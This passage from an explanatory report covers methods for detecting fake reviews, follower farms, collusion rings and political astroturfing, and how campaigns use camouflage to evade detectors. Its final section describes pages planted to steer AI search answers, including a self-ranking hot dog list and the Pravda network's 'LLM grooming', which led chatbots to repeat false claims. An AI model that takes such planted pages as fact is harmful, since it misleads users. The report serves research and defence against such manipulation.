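Hooi and colleagues first inserted 200 fake users and 200 client products into a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tried the attack without camouflage, with random camouflage, with camouflage aimed at popular products, and with hijacked accounts that had real histories. In the random and popular-product versions, each fake account had on average as many camouflage reviews as fraudulent ones. FRAUDAR's F-measure, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are, exceeded 0.95 for all four attacks once each fake account had reviewed about eight of the 200 client products. An older detector called SpokEn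 reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and the fraud was denser.

When the fraud was sparse, camouflage aimed at popular products was the easiest kind to detect. The fake accounts all connected to the same few bestsellers, which made a denser block, as in the toaster example.

The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a Twitter graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The block contained 68% of all possible edges, so the average follower in it followed about 2,900 of the 4,313 accounts.

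To check whether these accounts were fraudulent, the researchers randomly sampled 125 followers and 125 followed accounts. They mixed these samples with two control groups of 100 accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged. One control group was random, and the other matched the flagged accounts in number of followers. People labelled each account from its profile and tweets, without knowing which group it came from. The figures below count deleted and suspended accounts as fraudulent.

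| Group | Labelled fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Flagged followers | 57% |
| Flagged followed accounts | 40% |
| Control group with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random control group | 12% |

The matched group is the fairer comparison, and the gap between it and the flagged followed accounts is only 15 percentage points. The accounts' tweets were stronger evidence. Of the flagged accounts, 41% of the followers and 26% of the followed had tweeted adverts for TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services for gaining followers. In the control groups, nobody had mentioned TweepMe and very few had mentioned TweeterGetter. The tweets were independent evidence because FRAUDAR had used only the follower graph.

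The test shows that the method can find a large follower-buying scheme in a very large network, but not that it can identify a particular buyer's purpose. A politician who had bought followers from one of these services would have been one of 4,313 names.

### Where dense blocks are hard to find

FRAUDAR works best when a block has similar numbers of accounts and products. If every edge had a weight of 1, a single product with a thousand fake reviewers would score 1,000 / 1,001, and adding reviewers could never raise the score above 1. Ten fans who all followed the same ten singers would score 5. The journal version acknowledges this bias. The bias keeps the algorithm from returning one very popular product together with all its customers, but it also means that a manipulator who promotes only one thing can be harder for FRAUDAR to find than one who uses decoy targets.

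*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (Ban and Duan, 2018) presents S-tree, a method for unbalanced blocks that looks for products with nearly identical sets of reviewers. It assumes that fraud groups are usually "half isolated", meaning that fake accounts can review anything but the products they promote rarely attract honest reviews. This assumption fits unknown products better than popular ones.

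Vendors can also spread the work over more accounts. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used three million fake accounts to follow only 20 clients. Each client got a different subset of the accounts, a pattern researchers call loosely synchronised behaviour. If every account had followed three of the 20 clients, the unweighted score would have been just under 3, lower than that of the ten fans.

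FraudTrap deals with this by comparing the clients instead. For each pair of products or followed accounts, it divides the number of users who reviewed or followed both by the number who reviewed or followed either. Clients of the same vendor share many users even if no user serves all of them, so they form a tight group. Camouflage cannot change the result for a pair of clients, since reviewing a third product doesn't alter who reviewed those two. The vendor could avoid detection by never using an account for more than one client, but it would need a new set of accounts for every order.

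Small groups are also hard to detect, especially in communities where honest people have a lot in common. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested FRAUDAR and several other algorithms on peer review at computer science conferences. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and many have also submitted papers, so a group of dishonest reviewers can bid on each other's papers and then recommend them. The researchers added artificial rings of this kind to one real and one synthetic set of bids.

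When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group the best algorithm flagged overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. On the real bids, which came from 596 reviewers, FRAUDAR did very well with rings of 20 or more that made at least 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. It failed completely with a ring of 14, even when the members made every possible bid. On the larger synthetic data set, it succeeded only with the largest and densest rings. Colluders who escaped every detector could still get a fellow colluder assigned to up to 30% of their papers.

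Part of the reason is that honest specialists also bid on each other's papers. Jecmen and colleagues found many honest groups about as dense as a small ring, and an algorithm that uses only the bids cannot distinguish these groups from rings. But the algorithms also missed some rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. Camouflage is riskier in peer review than on Twitter, because a colluder who bids on other papers may have to review them.

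### Detecting the products that buy reviews

All these tests are limited because the researchers either invented the fraud or had to judge afterwards whether it was real. Sherry He and colleagues observed it directly by watching private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The groups averaged about 16,000 members, and sellers posted more than 500 requests a day in each one. A recruit bought the product, gave it five stars, and then received a refund from the seller, sometimes with a commission. The researchers took a random sample of about 1,500 products from these groups and compared them with 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same searches.

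These reviewers are much harder to recognise than bots because they are real customers who bought the product, and their other reviews may all be honest. He and colleagues therefore tried to detect the products with purchased reviews rather than the reviewers. They built a network in which two products are linked if they share a reviewer.

A shared pool of reviewers creates such links even if each seller recruits independently. If two sellers each get 100 reviews from a group of 16,000 people, all equally likely to respond, the expected number who review both products is 100 × 100 / 16,000, or about 0.6. A larger data set that the team also studied had 6.1 million reviewers of home and kitchen products. If two products without purchased reviews each drew 100 reviewers at random from those 6.1 million, the expected overlap would be 0.0016. The overlap expected for the two sellers is nearly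 400 times as large. If 50 sellers used the same group of 16,000, each product's expected overlaps with the other 49 would total about 30. Real customers don't choose at random, so two kettles without purchased reviews would share more reviewers than this calculation suggests, but the difference should remain large.

Nothing else the reviewers post can remove these connections. A recruit may write 500 honest reviews of books and shoes, but the two kettles still have a reviewer in common. The honest reviews also connect the books and shoes to the kettles. If the recruits' tastes vary, these extra connections will be spread thinly over many products, but an honest product that happened to be popular with recruits could still look suspicious.

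Network features alone gave an AUC of 0.890, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen product with purchased reviews above a randomly chosen comparison product. Guessing would give 0.5. Just two of these features gave an AUC of 0.879. One measures whether the products linked to a given product are also linked to each other, and the other measures whether those linked products are well connected. Image features alone reached only 0.592, and all features combined reached 0.932. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* reports an accuracy of 93%, which seems to be the combined model's AUC. That model classified 86% of the products correctly.

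He and colleagues then tried to find buyers without using any known examples. They divided about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters. Two of these contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those that the earlier classifier identified as buyers. The two methods are not fully independent, however, because both used network features. The main experiment is also limited because all the known buyers came from the same set of Facebook groups, which made them especially likely to share reviewers. A seller who recruited through friends or a separate service would have fewer links to other buyers.

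Decoys also cost more in this market than on a like farm. Camouflage is free because the recruits already shop for themselves, but to have 100 recruits praise somebody else's lamp as a false target, the kettle seller would have to refund the price of 100 lamps. He et al. give a similar reason for why they saw no seller buying bad reviews of a competitor's products.

The method would also flag any false targets. To avoid encouraging "five-star bombs" against rivals, He and colleagues suggest making suspicious products less visible in search results instead of banning their sellers. This removes the benefit of the reviews without shutting down a seller who may be innocent.

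Members of the same team later used only public information. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) ranked suspicious bursts of reviews and compared them with recruitment posts on Facebook. Of the top 100 bursts, 87 were for products the researchers had independently seen in such posts. The method also recovered 92.2% of the known recruited reviewers. Some of the other 13 bursts may have come from campaigns in groups the researchers did not observe, so precision at the top of the list may be higher than 87%. It is probably lower further down.

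Overgoor and colleagues applied the method to Amazon reviews up to 2023 and estimated that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases belonged to a pattern that strongly suggested coordinated recruitment. Some of these reviews could be honest. But the result suggests that regulators and journalists can look for purchased reviews without Amazon's private data.

### Shared addresses and devices

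A platform can also check whether accounts share phones or internet addresses, since a vendor that runs thousands of accounts may use the same ones for many of them. Ban and Duan build a second graph that joins each account to the addresses and devices it has used. They weight an address as more suspicious the more accounts it has, whereas they weight a product as less suspicious the more reviewers it has. They consider more than a thousand users on one address highly suspicious.

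Camouflage reviews have no effect on this graph, because reviewing another product does not change the phone the reviewer used. Honest users can still make the graph harder to interpret, since everyone in a university residence may appear to use the same address, including one person with 50 fake accounts.

Shared infrastructure is most useful for identifying who operates the accounts. In the like-farm study, researchers paid AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials to promote pages, and more than 200 accounts liked pages for both farms. The researchers therefore suspected that one operator ran both. Shared infrastructure is less useful for finding the true target, because all the operator's clients are connected to it in the same way.

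An investigator could learn more by comparing several campaigns. If the kettle seller ordered reviews three times from the same vendor and chose new false targets each time, the kettle might be the only product in all three blocks. The seller could prevent this by reusing the same false targets, but would then promote the lamp maker's product as much as the kettle. No study described here tested this approach, and the vendor's other regular clients would also appear in all three blocks.

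### Reviewer groups that change over time

Groups of fake reviewers adapt to these methods. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes groups that organise on private channels and space out their reviews of the same product to avoid creating a burst. Some also write negative text under a high star rating, which makes detectors that compare the two less reliable.

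Their detector is a graph neural network, a model that learns to classify each account partly from the accounts and products connected to it. It uses the timing of reviews, how varied an account's or product's neighbours are, and whether the same patterns of connection repeat at different scales. It was 89.8% accurate on Amazon data and 88.3% accurate on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social shopping platform. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the timing information, so timing still helps when reviews are staggered.

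The detector did much worse on products with fewer than 50 reviews, with accuracy of 74.5% on Amazon and 71.5% on Xiaohongshu. Its advantage over simpler models was also small on these products. On Amazon, it had slightly higher accuracy than a basic graph network but a slightly lower F-measure. This is a serious gap because a few fake reviews make the most difference to a product that has hardly any real ones. A new product also shares few reviewers with other products, so the network around it contains little evidence.

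Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one platform works on another. The F-measure was about 0.78 to 0.80 between Amazon and Yelp without retraining, and it rose by three or four points when the researchers labelled 5% of the new platform's data. Transfer from Amazon to Xiaohongshu worked less well, partly because the model could not match English reviews with Chinese posts.

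## Political astroturfing mixed with unrelated posts

In astroturfing, one organiser directs people or software that pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots movement. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) explains that the posts may all be true, since the deception is about who is posting and how much independent support exists.

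Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a wider term for accounts that act together while their operators mislead others about who they are. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. For example, activists who agree to post at the same hour are coordinated but authentic, while a person with one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. Most detection software measures only coordination.

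A political astroturfing campaign has to put its message where people will read it, whereas a seller can promote a product with star ratings alone. The campaign mainly needs to hide that its accounts are connected, and posting about other subjects can help. Investigators have documented three campaigns whose accounts posted a lot of unrelated material, for quite different reasons.

### South Korea's secret service

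Before South Korea's presidential election in December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service used Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Eight days before the vote, an opposition congressman found an agent in an office used for the campaign. She locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered emails that listed many of the accounts. Keller and colleagues found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012.

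The accounts were most active during office hours. Nearly half of their tweets were retweets, and about 45,000 of the other 100,000 were messages that several of the agency's accounts posted. More than 85% of the copies appeared within a minute of each other.

The unrelated material came from a group of partly automated accounts that posted mostly newspaper headlines. Keller and colleagues do not describe the headlines as cover, and their purpose is unclear. They could have made the accounts look normal. They could also have served two aims found in the court records, to draw attention away from bad news about the ruling party and to pollute discussion on platforms where liberals dominated. Or agents may simply have been filling quotas, because they had to report how many tweets they sent and how many followers they gained.

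Camouflage also has drawbacks for the organiser. Spreading posts over time means sending fewer of them, rewording them takes effort, and unrelated posts can obscure the real message. Agents also have little reason to work on the disguise, because the organiser can easily count their posts but needs much longer to judge whether an invented person is convincing.

### Fake trending topics in Turkey

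*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers pushed phrases onto Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. Hundreds of accounts each posted the phrase with a few random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and deleted the tweet within minutes. Twitter's algorithm did not check whether the tweets it counted still existed. In 71% of the attacks whose timing the researchers could follow, every tweet had been deleted before the phrase reached the list. People who clicked on the phrase saw none of these tweets, and the attackers' client could fill the empty page with its own posts.

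The random words got the tweets past spam filters, though no human reader would have found them convincing. Many of the accounts were hijacked and still used by their owners, so deleting the tweets hid the activity from the owners as well as the public. The owners' own posts gave the attackers a genuine history they didn't have to fabricate. Some accounts whose visible tweets backed the opposition had also posted and deleted a hashtag declaring love for President Erdoğan.

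The random words also made the attacks easy to detect. Elmas and colleagues had a 1% sample of all tweets, including notices of deletions. They flagged a trend if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets of this kind and more than 45% of all such tweets had been deleted. On test data, this rule detected 98.9% of the attacked trends with no false alarms. It identified 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving about 108,000 accounts.

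A researcher without the deletion notices would have missed all this. Several academic studies had mistaken a hashtag telling Syrians to get out of Turkey for a spontaneous expression of public feeling, but an attack had put it on the list.

### Spamouflage

*Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) describes a network on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked the Hong Kong protesters and Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. Between political posts, the accounts shared cat videos, dancing clips, landscapes, recipes and uplifting sayings. The investigators, who worked for Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, judged that the unrelated posts were meant as camouflage and named the network "Spamouflage Dragon". They inferred this purpose from the pattern of posts because they had no internal records like those from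 South Korea.

Some of the unrelated material seems to have been posted before the operators controlled the account, so it was not meant to hide anything. A YouTube channel called "Michael Welsh" had more than 796,000 views, almost all for episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British comedy. The last episode was posted in 2016, and nothing followed until a June 2019 video urging people in Hong Kong to support a controversial extradition law. That video got 45 views. An earlier owner had apparently built the audience before the operators bought or hijacked the channel.

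Spam is an imperfect cover because platforms also try to suppress it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that anti-spam systems on X (formerly Twitter) automatically hide some of the network's replies. According to a later Graphika report, the operators added more realistic personas, which drew most of the genuine engagement.

Nimmo and colleagues thought in 2019 that the network was not a state operation, but analysts now think its accounts are likely linked to China. The accounts were still active before the 2026 US midterm elections, as Tang reports in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). One account with more than 200,000 followers posed as a blog about Philippine culture while posting divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether the account had been hijacked or sold.

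Unrelated posts may sometimes serve a political purpose by themselves. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) quotes X's then head of product as saying that the Chinese government floods search results with pornography during unrest to keep people from finding news. If so, an investigator who looked for a political message in those posts would find none.

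### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general way to find accounts that work together. They assume that ordinary users act fairly independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts suggests coordination. They illustrate the steps with a study of tweets about the Hong Kong protests.

1. **Choose a trace.** This is the behaviour the accounts might share, such as a text, link, image, series of hashtags or posting time. Here it was images. The researchers reduced each picture to a summary of its colours, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies still matched. They left out accounts with fewer than five image tweets, which offered too little evidence.
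2. **Connect each account to its traces.** This produces a graph like those of reviewers and products, with images in place of products.
3. **Link the accounts to each other.** The strength of a link was the share of the two accounts' combined images that both had posted, called the Jaccard coefficient. For retweets, the researchers used a measure that gives popular tweets less weight, as FRAUDAR does with popular products.
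4. **Keep only the strong links.** The researchers kept the strongest 1% for images and the strongest 0.5% for retweets.
5. **Read off the clusters.** A cluster is a set of accounts that the remaining links join together. Of 2,945 accounts, 315 fell into three clusters, one that supported the protests and two that opposed them.

A weakness of the fourth step is that some links will always be in the top 1%, even if nobody has coordinated. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) presents a stricter test, which shuffles the connections between accounts and traces to see how often chance alone would produce a similarity as high as the real one. The test can also combine evidence from several traces.

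A group can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still not be an influence operation. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) extracted significantly dense groups from nearly every kind of trace they tried, but a group's density did not indicate how well it matched the operation they were looking for.

*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that accounts in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no tendency to share the same links at nearly the same time, so a detector that relied on this behavior would have missed them.

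### What unrelated posts do to the links

Suppose two accounts post the same 20 political messages and nothing else. Their Jaccard coefficient is 1. If each adds 80 unrelated posts, all different, the coefficient falls to 20/180, or 0.11, and it may drop below the cut-off for linking the accounts. But if both add the same 80 cat videos, the coefficient stays at 1 and the accounts share 100 posts instead of 20. Nimmo and colleagues found Spamouflage accounts that made this mistake, posting the same mixture of spam and politics in the same order.

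An investigator could instead count how many messages two accounts share. The count would stay at 20 no matter how many different cat videos the accounts added, but busy honest accounts also share many messages. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tried raw counts on news channels on the messaging app Telegram, and large ordinary channels ranked above the fake campaign they had planted. They therefore adjusted for how much each channel posted, which makes unrelated posts useful as camouflage again.

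### Tests on known campaigns

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on the South Korean campaign and on campaigns that Twitter had removed and made public. They linked two accounts if both posted the same original message within a minute of each other, or if, on at least ten occasions, both retweeted the same message within a minute of each other. Any account with a link counted as detected. Across the campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the method detected 74% of the accounts on average.

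The researchers compared the campaign's accounts with two groups of similar ordinary users. One group lived in the target country and tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts. The second group also used the hashtags that the campaign was trying to infiltrate. For the US campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the method detected more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. A grassroots campaign in Germany that encouraged vaccination showed about as little coordination as random users did, although one campaign is a small sample.

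The 1% figure may be too low for a whole platform. The method flags an account if it matches even one other account, and the comparison group for the US campaign was only as large as the campaign itself. With millions of users, each account would have many more chances to match another by chance.

A bigger problem is that most of the labels came from Twitter's own takedowns. If Twitter found the accounts because they posted in unison, a test for posting in unison would find them again. Better-hidden campaigns would be missing from the data. Schoch and colleagues doubt that Twitter used a very similar method, because it released data on some Iranian accounts months apart even though they had posted the same messages together.

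The South Korean case avoids this problem because the list came from the agents' own emails. Keller and colleagues also used the links to find 834 more suspects. The agency had shut down its accounts after the discovery, which provided a separate check on these suspects. Depending on the method used to find them, 1% to 8% were still active years later, compared with 40% of a random sample of users.

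### Inferring the campaign's aim

After finding a cluster, investigators still have to work out what it is promoting. Its most common topics may only be cover, so it helps to compare the cluster with other users. In South Korea, every group of users talked about the election, and their interest in it rose and fell at similar times. Words about North Korea were popular only among the agency's accounts and the suspects, with sharp peaks before the vote. The agency's accounts also retweeted right-wing commentators and rarely retweeted the liberals who were popular with everyone else. Court records confirmed that the agents had instructions to push the North Korean issue and promote those commentators.

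Investigators can also follow whatever recurs across accounts and platforms. Nimmo and colleagues noticed that several Twitter accounts kept linking to a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder, which mostly attacked Guo. They searched for its video titles on YouTube, then for links to the videos on Twitter and Facebook. The surrounding spam varied between groups of accounts, but the attacks on Guo and the protesters recurred.

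Changes in an account's behavior over time can separate an earlier owner's unrelated posts from the campaign's. Some Facebook accounts that had belonged to young men in Bangladesh suddenly began posting in Chinese. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes using such changes to find manipulated accounts in the first place.

These comparisons work against camouflage because ordinary users post similar things or because the camouflage varies between accounts. They would probably work less well against a false target, a second cause that the same accounts promote just as consistently. For example, some accounts in the Russian campaign posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, so an investigator who found only one side could easily have concluded that the campaign supported it. Schoch and colleagues found that shared messages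 connected the two sides in one network, and they describe the campaign's aim as polarising public opinion.

The true aim of political astroturfing may not be political. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that took turns using names such as @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be trying to take money from both sides by raising funds for each.

In Turkey, a cluster of accounts that pushed fake trends had no single aim because it belonged to a business. Elmas and colleagues labelled 6,566 fake trends from 2019. About a third were adverts, mostly for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example for jobs. Only 802 concerned party politics. One cluster had pushed 80 trends for the governing party and 80 for its main rival. An investigator therefore had to examine each trend to guess who had paid for it, as they would with a like farm's clients.

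The political part of a network can also be tiny. Zhang reports that X announced in August 2026 that it had found about 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted to influence US debate on AI and energy policy. X did not say what the others did. If the others posted only spam, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would include about one with political posts.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examines 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly posted repeated texts. The accounts' 495 million repeated posts were overwhelmingly non-political. An investigator who finds a few political posts among so much spam therefore cannot assume that the rest was there to hide them.

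Investigators also cannot tell from a coordination network whether its members are sincere. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections consisted of 404 accounts that had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message whenever someone died from gun violence. Real people may have chosen to protest this way, but matching hashtags are not enough to tell whether they did. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination. Investigators still have to read the posts and look for outside evidence.

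### When language models write the posts

Many posts still repeat the same text. In data running to March 2026, Ichikawa and colleagues found that the most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts. Only 2,327 of these matched exactly before the researchers removed differences such as emoji, links and spacing. But they defined coordination by repeated text, so they could not find campaigns in which every post was different.

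Language models make astroturfing campaigns cheap to run. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites evidence that people recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Investigators therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested whether detectors could still find those patterns. They collected real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added between five and twenty fake channels written by a language model. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day as camouflage. It also published either one or four posts that pushed a fictional claim.

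The table gives each detector's AUC for telling campaign channels from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What channels share | Campaign it detects | AUC | Change that weakens it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | Perfect | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with the same link | Perfect | No link | Uninformative |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
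| Similar wording | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it can match a Russian post with an English one. It found every campaign with four campaign posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in another language or the claims were vague. With one campaign post a day, the AUC remained high, but the ten most suspicious channels included at most one from the campaign, and often none.

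Camouflage helps explain the difference. Among ten ordinary posts, four campaign posts made up 29% of a channel's output, while a single one made up only 9%. If each campaign post matched one post from another fake channel, the strength of the link between the channels would fall by the same proportion, to about a third. Ordinary channels that relay the same news agencies also resemble each other, and some of them looked more suspicious than the campaign when each fake channel carried only one campaign post. The experiment did not vary the number of ordinary posts on the real data, so camouflage's effect is an inference from the formula.

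Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns led to false alarms that fell mostly on particular groups. In one such test, the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 17% of ordinary ones. It flagged 29% of ordinary channels that collect and relay open-source reports, 27% of Iran-aligned channels and 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Some groups had only a few channels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a detector like this could penalise communities whose members often repeat the same sources.

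Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model wrote the posts of most ordinary channels too. Every detector failed, partly because the fake channels published more camouflage than before, about 45 posts a day, but mainly because the ordinary channels resembled each other so closely. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The same problem could develop on real platforms as more people use language models to write their posts.

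In some of these simulations, ordinary channels saw the campaign's posts and repeated its claim in their own words, and the detector flagged some of these channels as members of the campaign. Since persuaded channels and fake ones can publish similar messages, Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest also examining each account's history, its place in the network over time and the direction of influence.

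## Web pages written to steer AI search answers

Someone who wants to influence an AI search tool can publish pages that hardly any human visits, because only the software needs to find them, whereas an astroturfing campaign fails if nobody reads its posts.

### How a page gets into an answer

AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, with the web as the collection of documents. When a user asks which kettle to buy, the software turns the question into search queries. The model then writes a single answer from the pages it receives, usually with links to some of them.

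*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that these systems rank pages by how closely they match the meaning of the rewritten queries. A page did better if its title and one of its paragraphs answered a question using the question's own wording. Assistants named well-known brands even when no retrieved page supported them, but they named a niche vendor mainly when a cited page on a third-party site mentioned it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) compared answers with web search switched on and off and found that famous brands had almost exactly the same advantage either way. Little-known brands therefore have the most to gain from planted pages.

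### Lists that rank their own publisher first

In one common tactic, a company publishes a "best of" list for its field, ranks its own product first, and fills the other places with real competitors. The competitors are decoys that make the advert look like a review. Anyone who checks who owns the website can identify the true target, but a user who reads only the assistant's answer may never see the website.

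In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a web page could steer AI search answers, as he described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up South Dakota contest. He put himself first, followed by a mix of made-up reporters and real ones who had agreed to be included. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact.

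The trick also worked without real competitors. Germain published a list of invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) repeated it. Few other pages covered either topic, so his had little competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot dog list with herself on top, the assistant still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his claim, although he had written in the BBC article that it was false.

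Germain also said that ChatGPT cites a company's self-ranking list in about 44% of cases. That figure seems to come from *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs. But the study found that 43.8% of the pages ChatGPT used as sources were "best" lists of any kind, including those by third parties. A recommended company's own list appeared in 34% of answers about software, 17% of those about agencies and 4% of those about consumer products.

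In *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, Wells (2026) counted citations instead of answers. Of 232,000 citations from six AI search tools answering questions about software, about 11% led to a list that promoted its publisher's own product. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT and just over 10% for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. The ChatGPT figure is compatible with Allsopp's 34%, because Allsopp counted an answer if it cited at least one such list, even if it had twenty citations. Wells works for Peec AI, which sells AI search data to marketers.

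AI search answers can cite a company's page without recommending the company. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, search consultant Ray looked at AI Overviews for 100 software questions on three dates between April and June 2026. Answers cited a company's ranking of itself and its competitors in 323 cases, and in 224 of those (69%) they did not recommend the company. They often recommended competitors from the list instead. Ray suspects that the lists now act as votes for those competitors. But the competitors were mostly established brands, which the answers might have recommended anyway.

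### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, covers a much wider range of subjects than a self-ranking list, which usually has one beneficiary. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the 150 sites counted by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had names that referred to regions of Ukraine. A few others had themes. The network copies its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

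One of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, and mixed news about Donald Trump with propaganda about Ukraine. The Trump stories may be camouflage, or the sites may copy whatever their sources publish. It's also unclear which of the network's many claims its operators care about most, or whether they have a single true target. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, thought the network was aimed more at chatbots than at people and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

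In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots it tested on 15 false stories from the Pravda network repeated them about a third of the time. The same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) described links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, user-written notes on X, and chatbot answers. The links on Wikipedia and X give a search tool more routes to the same claims.

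Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Almost all the citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered, so the researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. However, only three of their 13 questions were broad, so their evidence on broad topics is thin.

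More recent results look worse. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they were data voids. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims, many with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral in about 34% (48% of those that repeated it). The 20% and 34% are fairer to compare with Alyukov and colleagues' 5%, and much of the remaining gap may be due to the choice of questions.

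The two explanations are compatible, since a manipulator can look for a topic with little coverage, or invent one as Germain did, and publish pages on it. There is weaker evidence that the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training, because a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually retrieved it from the web. An auditor can test for this by asking the same question with web search switched off.

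### Tracing who published the pages

Wells detected self-ranking lists by comparing each site's domain name with the products its list recommended. This check fails if the seller pays somebody else to publish the list. Agencies now sell such articles as generative engine optimisation (GEO).

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one of these operations in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, much as the like-farm researchers had bought likes for empty pages. This gave them two accounts that they knew published paid articles. They collected the names of other clients from the accounts' articles, searched three publishing platforms for those names, and examined every account that turned up. An account that was still active in 2025 or later counted as part of the network if it met at least one of three conditions:

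- It promoted several clients.
- It shared a title with another account that promoted the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The search found 3,755 accounts. The rule's precision and recall were both about 92% on a sample that one person labelled without seeing these signals.

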